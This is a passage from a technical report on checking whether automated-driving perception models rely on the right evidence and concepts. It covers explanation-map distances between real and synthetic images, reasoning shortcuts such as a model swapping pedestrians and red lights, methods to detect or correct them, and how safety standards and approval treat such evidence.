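c_k(x) = B_k(x) / max(1, A_k(x))

A_k is the number of cells in class k, and B_k is the sum of their map values. The distance is again a mean squared difference:

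C-DFF(x_r, x_s) = (1/19) Σ_k (c_k(x_r) − c_k(x_s))²

The individual differences, c_k(x_s) − c_k(x_r), show which classes gained or lost importance in the synthetic image. If the road cells average 0.03 in the real image and 0.01 in the synthetic one, the difference for the road is −0.02. The classes come from the segmentation network, not the model under test, so the comparison could show that the model's output depends on the area around a pedestrian, but not that the model classifies the pedestrian as a red light.

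### Ten image generators and three fixed models

The November study used 96 pairs of real and synthetic images from three scenes. The real images came from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives. The same scenes exist in Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy with the same camera path. The researchers trained ten image generators to reproduce the Virtual KITTI 2 images from a plan of the objects in the scene, and used the generators' output as the synthetic half of each pair. Each generator made its own version of all 96 images.

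Three fixed models then processed the images. One predicts a steering angle, and the other two, both parts of the driving network YOLOP, mark the drivable road and the lane lines. None detects pedestrians or traffic lights. Each of the 96 scenes had ten synthetic versions, which gave 960 comparisons per model and 2,880 in total.

If matching outputs were a good sign of matching evidence, output agreement and map distance would have a strong negative correlation. The table shows the rank correlations that Safaei and colleagues found, where 0 means no relationship.

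| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | Correlation on two further scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

For steering, closer values went with slightly more distant maps, the reverse of the expected relationship. The last column covers 60 pairs from scenes that the generators had not trained on, and none of its values differs clearly from zero. In the main benchmark, map distance also correlated only weakly with a standard measure of visual similarity and with a comparison of the models' internal activity, no stronger than 0.22 in either direction. Using a version of the distance that ignores strength changed the correlations by no more than 0.05, so the mixing of location and strength does not explain why they are weak.

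To find cases that seemed faithful but had shifted evidence, the researchers also ranked every case by apparent fidelity, which combines visual similarity and output agreement, and separately by the larger of its two map distances. By their rule, 426 of the 2,880 cases (14.8%) combined high apparent fidelity with a large shift in evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 389 (13.5%).

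The excess is about 37 cases, or 1.3 percentage points. It is statistically significant but very small, and two unrelated rankings would have produced almost as many cases. Apparent fidelity did not make these cases less common. If it were a good sign that the model relies on the same evidence in real and simulated images, the share would have been well below 13.5%.

"High fidelity" here only means high compared with the rest of the benchmark. On scales where 1 is perfect, the average output agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable road and 0.12 for lane lines. One lane-line example that the researchers present as apparently faithful has an agreement of 0.20, so an engineer would probably reject that image based on its output alone. The benchmark therefore provides less evidence about the images that matter most in validation, those whose outputs closely match the real ones.

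The correlations could also be weak because the map distance is mostly noise, which would hardly correlate with anything. To rule this out, the researchers needed a case where they already knew what the model relied on.

### The planted-cue control

They created such a case by retraining two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering value, while the road gave no information about it. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so the copy had to keep using the road.

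The training worked as intended. The first copy's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the value encoded in the patch and barely changed when the road changed. The second copy's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the original model's.

On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch to encode the original model's own prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, scoring 0.66, so comparing outputs could not reveal which copy was not using the road, although the maps could.

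| Model | Map's concentration on the patch (chance = 1) | Map distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | – |
| Copy that reads the road | 0.7 | 0.00023 |
| Copy that reads the patch | 3.5 | 0.00049 |

The patch-reading copy was 2.1 times as far from the original as the other copy was, and its map concentrated more on the patch in all 60 images. This is good evidence that the steering model's maps respond to a real difference in what a model relies on.

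The maps were still quite blurred. The patch covered 4.9% of the image and received only about 17% of the map's total (3.5 times chance), although the copy's predictions depended almost entirely on it. An engineer who did not know about the patch might have overlooked it. The road-reading copy also had a distance well above zero, so a moderate distance does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

The control compared different models on the same images, whereas validation compares one model on real and simulated images. The researchers also tried planting a cue in the synthetic images but found no significant response, which they attribute to their simplified planting method. They could not build an equivalent control for the two YOLOP models, so the strongest evidence for the method covers only steering.

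### How reliable the maps are

A map is an estimate and may vary with the method used. Safaei and colleagues recalculated the distances with a simpler method, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The distances from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable-road model, but only 0.13 for the steering model and 0.11 for the lane-line model. For the latter two models, the methods therefore gave largely different results for which images had shifted evidence. With both methods, output agreement was at most weakly linked to map distance.

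A map can partly reflect the image instead of what the model has learned. After the researchers replaced all of the steering model's learned weights with random ones, its maps still had a correlation of 0.56 with the originals. Random variation in the search is a smaller concern. When the researchers repeated the search from slightly different starting points, the maps for the same image had average rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93.

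Explanation methods also disagree outside driving. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four methods' explanations of the same diabetes prediction. One method ranked a family-history score as most important, while another ranked glucose first. Body mass index counted towards diabetes in one explanation and against it in another. Rawal and colleagues also point out that many methods test a model on artificial inputs unlike any real data, and that someone can exploit this to hide what the model uses. The same concern applies to decisive-evidence maps, because the altered image may not look like anything a camera would record.

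Tests of explanation methods do not easily show which method is right. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, explains that when tests alter parts of an image, the results depend on how large those parts are and what replaces them.

The planted patch was also easy to find because the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on cues such as a hospital tag on X-rays. Investigators could use several explanation methods to confirm that a model relied on a visible cue they already suspected. The methods were much less useful for unknown cues or subtle ones such as a blurred background, and some falsely indicated that a normal model relied on the cue. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people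 find the problem unless they knew about the possible cues beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the method used for decisive-evidence maps, but an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut in a simulator faces the same difficulty.

Small objects are a particular problem in driving. Each grid cell covers about 78 by 24 pixels of a KITTI image, so a distant traffic light or pedestrian fills only part of a cell and shares its value with the background. A finer grid barely changed the overall correlations, but the results by concept are unreliable for small classes. In one example, the "rider" class had the largest gain but occupied only a few cells.

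### Changes since the earlier papers

The 2025 paper compared 2,126 pairs and made its maps differently, by masking parts of the image and filling them in. It also found only weak correlations between output agreement and map distance: −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable road and +0.13 for lane lines. The steering correlation has the opposite sign in the November study, which is another reason to give the sign little weight.

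For one image pair in the 2025 paper, Safaei and colleagues adjusted the synthetic image so that the drivable-road model's output matched its output on the real image more closely. The output error fell by 74%, but the map distance rose by 16%.

*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) introduced the concept version in October. Its steering maps did not show the smallest change that produced the intended shift, because in a sample of 50 images the search typically ended 0.40 away from its target output, against a tolerance of 0.08. The November study addressed this by keeping the smallest change that achieved at least 80% of the shift.

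The concept results also changed. In October, poles became more important in the synthetic images for both YOLOP models, while in the November averages they became less important. Both results may be right, because the synthetic images came from Virtual KITTI itself in October and from the new generators in November. But the results don't yet support a general conclusion about which objects simulators get wrong.

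The papers' results differ most on whether developers can use the measure to improve synthetic images. In 2025, adjusting a generator's settings to reduce the map distance worked for all three models. In November, the researchers retrained whole generators instead, and none of the nine with extra training goals produced a significantly smaller distance than the plain one. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The reason for the difference is unclear because the method for making the maps, the type of adjustment and the test images had all changed.

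The failed generators also show that a small concept distance can mislead. The three tuned for the steering model produced visibly poor images, yet one of them had the smallest average concept distance of all ten for the lane-line model.

### Independent studies

Other groups have used different measures to compare explanation maps between simulation and reality. Park, Pahk and colleagues (2023) studied a lane-detection network in *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations*. In the network's last encoder layer, maps of simulated roads had a similarity of 0.88 to maps of real ones, which rose to 0.97 after another network made the simulated images look more realistic. However, they compared only how often each brightness value occurred in the maps, so two maps with the same values in completely different places would count as identical.

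Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, instead checked whether a model's map fell on the relevant objects, such as the vehicles it was meant to detect. This can reveal a model that relies on the wrong part of the image in both reality and simulation. They tested 13 existing measures of image quality and two of their own. The measure that best predicted errors in vehicle detection tended to fall as errors in the maps rose. This supports the view that a model's output and the evidence it relies on need separate checks.

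Some evidence links steadier maps to better driving. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three driving policies, and the one whose maps changed least between simulation and reality also drove furthest in both. Three policies are too few to show a general relationship, and the paper warns that a plausible map does not guarantee successful control. None of these studies used the distance that Safaei and colleagues propose, so they support the general idea more than this particular measure.

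### What a small distance leaves open

Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a large distance as a possible reason to question a simulated result and examine the scene, but not treating a small distance as proof of safety. Their experiments cover single images from one camera and do not test how a vehicle behaves over time. A manufacturer could use the distances to decide which simulated tests to repeat on a track, and might include them in the legal credibility assessment.

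The comparison also requires a real image of the same scene. This is practical for a simulator that reproduces recorded drives, but not for conflicts too dangerous to stage, where simulation is most valuable. For such scenes, the 2025 paper suggests checking whether the evidence stays consistent as testers vary the simulation. This check could reveal an unstable model, but not one that consistently relies on a cue present in every simulated version.

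Even a perfect measure of mechanism parity would not detect a shortcut that works the same way in real and simulated images. For example, a model that reports pedestrians as red lights may rely on the pedestrian in both the real image and its simulated copy. Its two maps would then match, and the small distance between them would not show that the model was using the wrong concept.

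## Checking and correcting the concepts inside a model

To find a concept that is wrong in both simulation and reality, someone has to compare the model's output with what is in the scene. Developers can also work out before training which wrong concepts the rules would allow.

### Counting the possible shortcuts

The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, includes a program called countrss. A developer gives it the rules and the combinations of concepts in the training data, and it counts the concept remappings that still produce perfect labels. A count above one means that shortcuts are possible.

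The program represents each remapping as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each value of a true concept and a column for each value of a reported concept. It then encodes the requirement that all labels be correct as a logical formula. Each solution to the formula is one acceptable grid, and existing solvers can count the solutions without listing them. For large tasks, a solver estimates the count to within a chosen margin with a chosen probability.

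In one example, a model has three yes-or-no concepts, and the label is "yes" only if all three are present. With all eight combinations in the training data, six remappings of the concepts give perfect labels. If the label is instead "yes" whenever an odd number of concepts is present, there are 24 such remappings, or 192 with only one training example.

A serious limitation of the grid is that it lets each reported concept depend on only one true concept. For the red light and the pedestrian, it allows only the correct remapping and shortcut B, which swaps the two concepts. It excludes shortcut A, whose red-light output responds to both. The program would therefore find one shortcut instead of 26, which is reassuring only if the network has the same restriction. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues explain that without this restriction the formula would be far too large for current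 solvers. The program also does not cover BDD-OIA, the dataset of real dashcam frames.

The method in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* checks whether the rules allow exactly one mapping, which is enough for a developer who only needs a yes or no. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) argues that evaluators can treat two shortcuts as the same failure if they differ only by a symmetry of the rules. Treating them as the same is risky if the rules might change. For example, shortcut A reports every reason to stop as a red light, and its mirror image reports every reason to stop as a pedestrian. The two are equivalent under the original rule, but in an ambulance allowed to pass red lights, shortcut A would cause it to drive at pedestrians, while the mirror image would only cause unnecessary stops at red lights.

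These methods analyse the task, so they can warn a developer about shortcuts but cannot show whether a trained network has learned one.

### Scoring the concepts on annotated images

The most direct check of a trained model compares its concept outputs with human labels of what is visible in a set of images. The evaluator records the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each predicted combination. If the model has the right concepts, all frames fall on the diagonal. With shortcut B, all frames in the "pedestrian only" row fall in the "red light only" column.

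Scoring each concept separately can hide the same mistake. Suppose 90 of 100 test frames show both a pedestrian and a red light, five show only a pedestrian and five show only a red light. A model with shortcut B reports a pedestrian in 95 frames, correctly in 90 of them, and misses the pedestrian in the other five. Its F1 score for pedestrians is 95%, although it is wrong about every frame that contains only one of the two. Concept collapse is zero for shortcut B, so measuring it would not reveal the error either.

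The choice of frames therefore matters more than their number. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that some of BDD-OIA's 21 concepts are marked in fewer than 1% of the training frames, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain no more than one or two examples of each of these rare concepts. It is better to select frames for each important combination of concepts. If a model classifies both concepts correctly in 300 independently chosen frames that show a pedestrian and no red light, its error rate on such frames is probably below 1%. Annotators must mark every visible concept, whereas BDD-OIA marks only the reason for the driver's action.

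Renaming the outputs after training can repair some errors. If the confusion matrix reveals shortcut B, an engineer can swap the names "pedestrian" and "red light". This works for only one of the 26 shortcuts. A table that translates whole combinations would repair five, but no renaming can repair shortcut A, because the model gives the same output for a red light, a pedestrian or both.

### Changing one object

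Testing on annotated images shows whether a model's concept outputs are right but not what caused them. A detector might rely on the crossing to recognise pedestrians and still score well if nearly all the pedestrians in the test are on crossings. In a more controlled check, the evaluator gives the model two versions of a scene that differ in one object and records which concept outputs change.

| Change to the scene | Correct concepts | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
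|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian to an empty road | "Pedestrian" turns on | "Red light" turns on | "Red light" turns on |
| Add a red light to an empty road | "Red light" turns on | "Red light" turns on | "Pedestrian" turns on |
| Add a pedestrian at a red light | "Pedestrian" turns on | Nothing changes | "Red light" turns on |

Eight of the 26 shortcuts pass the first test. Two of those also pass the second, and none passes all three. The car stops in every changed scene, so its action would not reveal any of the shortcuts.

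The generator for SDD-OIA, the dataset of computer-generated street scenes, could produce such pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues used it to compare average scores over whole test sets, which is a less specific test. An evaluator could also check for context shortcuts by adding a pair that shows the same pedestrian on a crossing and in the middle of a block.

The result depends on how realistic the change is, as with any edited or simulated image. A model that passes with one pedestrian may also still fail with people in wheelchairs or dark clothing.

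### Disagreement among models trained to differ

Without annotated images, developers can train several concept extractors on the same task and check whether they agree. Successful models should all learn the same concepts if the rules and data allow only one set, but may learn different ones if several sets are possible.

Models trained in the same way may also all learn the same shortcut, so Marconato and colleagues designed a method called BEARS that rewards them for disagreeing. It trains the extractors one after another. Number t in the sequence maximises

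log-likelihood + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ p̄_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

Here p_t is the new extractor's probability distribution over concepts, and p̄_t is the average over all extractors so far, including the new one. The first term rewards correct actions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the new extractor differs more from the average. The third, entropy, rewards uncertainty about the concepts. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the three terms.

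Suppose one extractor has learned shortcut A and another its mirror image. For an image with only a pedestrian, the first assigns a probability of 1 to a red light, and the second assigns a probability of 1 to a pedestrian. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, but the action remains certain because both concepts lead to "stop". If both extractors recognise green lights correctly, the average stays confident about green lights.

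A single extractor usually cannot represent this uncertainty, because it treats its concepts as independent. If it gave the red light and the pedestrian a probability of 0.5 each, it would also give "neither" a probability of 0.25, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. Training therefore pushes it towards certainty, even when there is no basis for choosing between the two.

Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on BDD-OIA with DeepProbLog, the model that sums the probabilities of all concept combinations leading to an action. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

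| Method | All concepts together | Forward and stop concepts | Right-turn concepts | Left-turn concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 84 | 75 | 79 | 59 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 79 | 62 | 71 | 37 |
| With a probabilistic concept bottleneck | 68 | 26 | 26 | 11 |
| With BEARS | 58 | 14 | 10 | 2 |

BEARS had the lowest error in every column, and its advantage over the ordinary ensemble suggests that the reward for disagreement matters. But its error of 58 points for all the concepts together is still very large. A low calibration error also does not make the concepts correct. For example, a "pedestrian" output that is right half the time and always 50% confident is perfectly calibrated but of little use to a car.

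BEARS deliberately looks for alternatives that ordinary training might never find, so disagreement among its extractors is evidence that the task permits wrong concepts, not that a particular finished model has learned them. Even if the extractors agree, the concepts may be wrong, since a small ensemble may miss a shortcut or all its members may share one. Ensembles of 5 to 10 extractors were enough in the experiments, but training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

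A newer method, NeSyDM, trains one model instead of an ensemble. The overview describes it as a diffusion model that starts with every concept hidden and fills them in step by step, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. NeSyDM matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

### Labelling the concepts

Once developers know that shortcuts are possible, they can use the counting formula to see how much a correction would help. The table applies the formula to the two-concept example, using constraints that Marconato and colleagues derived in 2023. It covers only deterministic shortcuts and assumes that training reaches the best possible result.

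| Correction during training | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Label both concepts, but only in scenes with just a pedestrian | 8 |
| Require the concepts to distinguish all four types of scene | 5 |
| Label pedestrians in all scenes | 3 |
| Label red lights in all scenes | 3 |
| Label both concepts in all scenes | 0 |
| Make each reported concept depend only on its own true concept | 0 |

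Labelling adds a penalty for wrong concepts to the training objective. If people label only pedestrians, the model must still output "red light only" correctly, because stopping requires a reason and the labels rule out "pedestrian". It can still be wrong about the red light when a pedestrian is present. "Pedestrian only" and "both" each have two possible outputs, so four remappings remain. One is correct, and the other three are the same harmless shortcuts that remained after adding the ambulance's emergency rule.

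If people label only red lights, three shortcuts remain, and these can miss a pedestrian crossing at a red light. Two of them would send an ambulance towards a pedestrian. A developer who can label only one concept should therefore choose the one that is more dangerous to get wrong.

The second row of the table shows why labelling a few types of scene may not be enough. An expressive network can learn the labelled combination and still misreport the others. Marconato and colleagues note that in the worst case people would have to label every combination, which is impossible for BDD-OIA's 21 concepts. Real networks often apply what they learn from one combination to others, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

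Developers can use fewer labels by choosing carefully which objects to label. In an experiment with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues began with ten labelled red squares and then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. When they used BEARS to estimate uncertainty, 50 requests raised concept accuracy above 90%. When they used DeepProbLog's own estimates, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing objects at random, because the model assigned high confidence even to its wrong predictions.

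A large pretrained model can also supply the labels, but such models can get even basic concepts wrong. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed concept labels to make their vision-language model useful on SDD-OIA. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead uses a simulator in which a rule-based planner drives, and trains the driving model on a record of the planner's decisions and the reasons for them. This is much cheaper than paying annotators. However, the paper warns that readable reasoning does not guarantee correct behaviour, since the planner has blind spots and simulation differs from reality.

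### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tried to get more from a small number of labels. Their network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each concept, it averages the embeddings of a few labelled examples to get a prototype. It then classifies a new image by its distance d from each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d²)

The sum covers the alternatives, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". If the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the probability of a pedestrian is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 88%.

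Every prediction of a prototype-based network depends on the labelled examples, whereas in an ordinary network a few labels can lose their influence as training continues on thousands of unlabelled images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example of each concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every image, if the embeddings of each concept form a separate cluster. This is a strong assumption for street scenes, where a pedestrian may be a few pixels tall or half hidden behind a van.

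The method worked very well on handwritten digits. The training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each labelled with its sum. The table gives concept F1 scores for three types of neuro-symbolic model.

| Correction | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
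| Entropy and these labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and these labels | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Only prototypes worked well for all three models, but they lowered the semantic loss model's F1 score for the sums from 99 to 74.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 BDD-OIA frames, less than 1% of the training set. They chose the frames so that every concept had at least six positive examples. They compared several ways of using these labels with DeepProbLog.

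| Use of the 126 labelled frames | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 8 | 82% | 61 |
| Training on them beforehand | 5 | 85% | 52 |
| Ordinary concept labels during training | 11 | 51% | 53 |
| Prototypes | 16 | 35% | 41 |

Prototypes doubled the concept score to 16, which is still very low. The standard deviations were 13 points without the labels and 15 with prototypes. If these describe the variation between the ten training runs, the increase is only about 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance. The fall in collapse is much clearer, since the model used many more combinations of concepts, although it still often chose the wrong ones.

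The action score fell by 20 points, which would be a serious problem in a car. Andolfi and Giunchiglia expected some decline in the action scores because the other models often predict that a rare item is absent, which is usually correct. This could explain why accuracy fell from 77% to 63%, but it does not easily explain the lower F1 score, because F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting that an item is absent. The experiment supports using prototypes to reduce collapse on real driving images, but does not yet show that they produce reliable concepts.

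### Corrections without concept labels

Several corrections reward the model for giving different scenes different reports. Reconstruction adds a second network, the decoder, which is trained to redraw the image from the reported concepts. With shortcut A, the decoder gets the same report for a pedestrian and a red light, so it cannot draw both correctly. But with shortcut B, it can still learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the report is "red light". In the counting example, the three "stop" scenes must have three different reports, which allows 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 remappings, of which five are shortcuts.

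Reconstructing an image of a street is much harder than reconstructing an image of a digit. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for images like those in BDD-OIA unless developers know where each object is. The decoder used for reconstruction also makes the model larger and harder to train.

Contrastive learning takes fewer resources. The developer makes two altered copies of each image and trains the model to output the same concepts for both copies, but different concepts for different images. This also discourages shortcut A but does not affect the swap. Driving images must be altered with care so that the concepts stay the same. Cropping could remove a pedestrian, and changing the colours could turn a red light green.

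An entropy term rewards the model for using all combinations of concepts about equally often across a batch of images. It takes little computing, but as Marconato and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that the concepts will be right. In real traffic, for instance, some combinations are more common than others. If 80 of 100 "stop" images show only a red light, the term would reward a model for wrongly reporting some of those red lights as pedestrians.

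Smoothing prevents the model from assigning all its probability to any one combination of concepts. This rules out deterministic shortcuts, but a model can still give "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each whenever either is present. It then outputs the correct action, but its concept predictions don't show whether there is a red light or a pedestrian.

### Adding rules, tasks and expert estimates

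Developers can also make the task less ambiguous, for example by training the model on several tasks that use the same concepts, such as ordinary and emergency driving. This requires correct actions for every task, but recordings of ordinary cars contain no examples of driving through red lights in an emergency. The position where the driver stopped is easier to obtain because it is already in the recording.

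Another way is to add a rule about the concepts, such as the one against reporting a red and a green light together. Suppose the model already recognises green lights, and the training data include pedestrians crossing while the car has a green light. The model must report a reason to stop in these scenes, and the rule excludes a red light, so it has to report the pedestrian. The number of acceptable remappings falls from 81 to 27. The remaining errors occur in scenes without a green light, where the rule has no effect. The rule is easy to write, but it only helps if the data include scenes with both a crossing pedestrian and a green light.

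*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses expert estimates instead of strict rules. Its driving experiment reduces BDD-OIA to six concepts and a stop-or-go decision, and starts from what experts consider likely in traffic. Such estimates could help when a model swaps two concepts. If experts expect far more red lights than pedestrians, a model that reports the reverse will look suspicious. The estimates would help less if both concepts were equally common, and wrong estimates could introduce new errors.

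In the experiment, using the correct action to infer the concepts hardly changed the concept scores for most of the methods compared, because one stop-or-go answer gives very little information about six concepts. The stop rule agreed with the dataset's stop labels 97.1% of the time, so some errors would remain even if a model identified every concept correctly.

### Processing objects separately

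Restricting what each output can depend on can remove all 26 shortcuts without any concept labels. The "pedestrian" output may depend only on whether a pedestrian is present, and the "red light" output only on whether a red light is present. On an empty road, both outputs must be off, or the car would stop for no reason. If a pedestrian then appears, the "red light" output cannot change, so the "pedestrian" output must turn on to make the car stop. The same reasoning applies to the red light. When both are present, both outputs therefore turn on, as they should.

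This is very hard to guarantee with real images. Every pixel can contain information about either concept, so someone would have to separate the objects and send each to the right part of the network. But sending a pedestrian to the "pedestrian" part requires knowing that it is a pedestrian, which is what the network was supposed to learn. Marconato and colleagues note that BDD-OIA would need boxes around the objects, drawn either by people or by a detector that can make mistakes. If the detector was trained on labelled pedestrians, developers still rely on concept labels from that earlier stage.

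In a weaker version that is easier to build, a detector finds objects without naming them, and the same small network then classifies each one separately. This prevents the network from mixing up two objects in the same image, which is enough for adding digits if the training data cover all the possible sums, but not for the driving rule. If the network must call each object either a red light or a pedestrian, three shortcuts remain, including A and B. It can call them all red lights, call them all pedestrians, or swap the two, and the car will still always stop.

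Giving each concept its own network is even less effective if every network receives the whole image. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's DeepProbLog baseline used 21 separate networks, each receiving the whole image, and its concept score on BDD-OIA was only 8.

According to the overview, no correction has prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Concept labels, prototypes, abductive learning and entropy have all failed to do so, and researchers have not yet tested whether the others do.

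### What access the methods need

An outside assessor could use some of these checks without retraining the model, but would need the manufacturer's cooperation.

| Check | What the assessor needs | If the model has no explicit concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shortcuts | The rules and the concept combinations in the training data | Does not apply |
| Scoring concepts | Concept outputs for the assessor's annotated images | Requires access to internal activity |
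| Changing one object | Concept outputs for pairs of scenes | Shows only changes in driving |
| BEARS | The training data, the training software and computing time | Does not apply |

Scoring concepts and changing one object require the least access. The assessor only needs to submit images and read the concepts, so the manufacturer can keep its training data and the network's weights private. BEARS and nearly all the corrections are more realistic for the manufacturer itself, because they require retraining the model.

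End-to-end driving models are harder to check because they may have no concept outputs or written rules. Evaluators can instead look for patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to concepts, as Bortolotti and colleagues did on SDD-OIA. To do this, they need annotated images and access to the internal activity, which a manufacturer may be reluctant to give.

Finding such a pattern also does not prove that the model uses it, as Cercola and colleagues' obstacle test on Alpamayo-1.5 showed. An assessor without internal access can still add a pedestrian to a scene and watch the car brake, but this does not show which concept caused the braking, because the car would also brake for a red light.

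## Whether approval should require evidence about concepts

A manufacturer has little reason to give an assessor access to a model's concepts unless approval requires it. Whether approval requires it currently depends largely on what the manufacturer claims about perception in its safety case.

### Where a shortcut breaks the argument

Suppose the main claim is that the vehicle will not hit pedestrians in its ODD. The manufacturer might support it with two smaller claims, that the software recognises pedestrians and that the car stops whenever the software reports one. Together, these claims also cover scenes that nobody has tested. The table adds a third claim, about updates.

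| Claim | Evidence a manufacturer might offer | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises pedestrians | Test runs in which the car stopped for them | A comparison of the software's reports with what was on the road |
| The car stops when the software reports a pedestrian | Simulations with object lists, or a proof about the rule layer | None for this claim, but it does not cover people the software fails to report |
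| The car will still be safe after a change to its rules | The old test results | Tests of pedestrians and red lights under the new rules |

If the model has learned shortcut B, which swaps pedestrians and red lights, the first claim is false and the second is true. The car stops for people, but not for the reason given in the safety case, so the argument no longer supports the main claim in untested scenes or under new rules.

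More braking tests would not help distinguish correct concepts from swapped ones. Suppose an assessor initially considers correct concepts nine times as likely as swapped ones. Both kinds of model would stop in all of a thousand tests, so the odds would remain 9 to 1. The assessor then checks the model's output for one image of a pedestrian with no red light. If a correct model outputs "pedestrian" for 99% of such images and a swapped one for 1%, a single correct output raises the odds to 9 × 99 = 891 to 1. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a little evidence about concepts can be more informative here than a lot of evidence about braking.

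How engineers divide the system into parts may affect whether a safety case includes such evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a widely cited method for building a safety case while developing a machine-learned component. Developers start from the safety requirements for the whole system and work through six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. They end each stage by filling in a standard argument with their evidence. The method produces 34 items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system.

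The requirements for a learned pedestrian detector will concern detecting pedestrians, but the corresponding requirement for an end-to-end model can be just to stop in time. A developer could then carefully complete all six stages without checking whether the model distinguishes a person from a red light.

### What the standards cover

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without an equipment fault. Engineers who use it look for a system's limitations and the conditions that turn them into hazardous behaviour. A detector that needs a crossing to recognise pedestrians fits this approach well, because a person in the middle of the block triggers the failure. Swapped concepts fit less well, because no traffic situation makes the swap dangerous under the ordinary rule. Engineers would have to consider rules that the car does not yet follow.

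*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262, the older standard on equipment faults, explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The paper describes ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses poor robustness, generalisation and explainability, and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images).

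*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains that the standard also addresses the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring of the software while it runs. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the AI's safety requirements partly from a definition of its possible inputs and from weaknesses found in operation.

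These measures should help against spurious correlations. A check of data coverage might show, for example, that nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are on crossings. But it would not rule out a reasoning shortcut, which can remain even when the data contain every combination of concepts. Robustness tests would not rule one out either, because a model can swap two concepts consistently in rain, fog and darkness.

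*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that manufacturers have already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. It argues that this assumption is wrong for systems that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Even if a manufacturer did set such targets, deriving them only from crash risk would allow a model to confuse two concepts every time, as long as the confusion never changed the car's behaviour and so added no risk.

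UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, requires rigorous justification of safety claims. It also identifies problems specific to neural networks, including non-determinism and inputs altered to mislead the network. An assessor could use the requirement for justification to reject braking as proof that the system recognised an object, but only if the manufacturer had claimed that it did. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems, so a claim about perception would be only part of the argument it addresses.

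A rule that applied only to "AI-based systems" would also need a settled definition of the term. Nolte and Salem (2025) warn that contradictory definitions can put companies at a disadvantage in tightly regulated markets such as the European Union. They add that manufacturers need convincing arguments for why a given standard does not apply to their system.

### What regulators and industry have proposed

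Some participants in the UN discussions oppose design requirements for artificial intelligence. At an early session of the working party, a Russian expert argued against such requirements because AI is software and therefore a design feature (session report on GlobalAutoRegs). He also thought it impossible to verify the performance of AI systems, and suggested that the audit could cover risk reduction.

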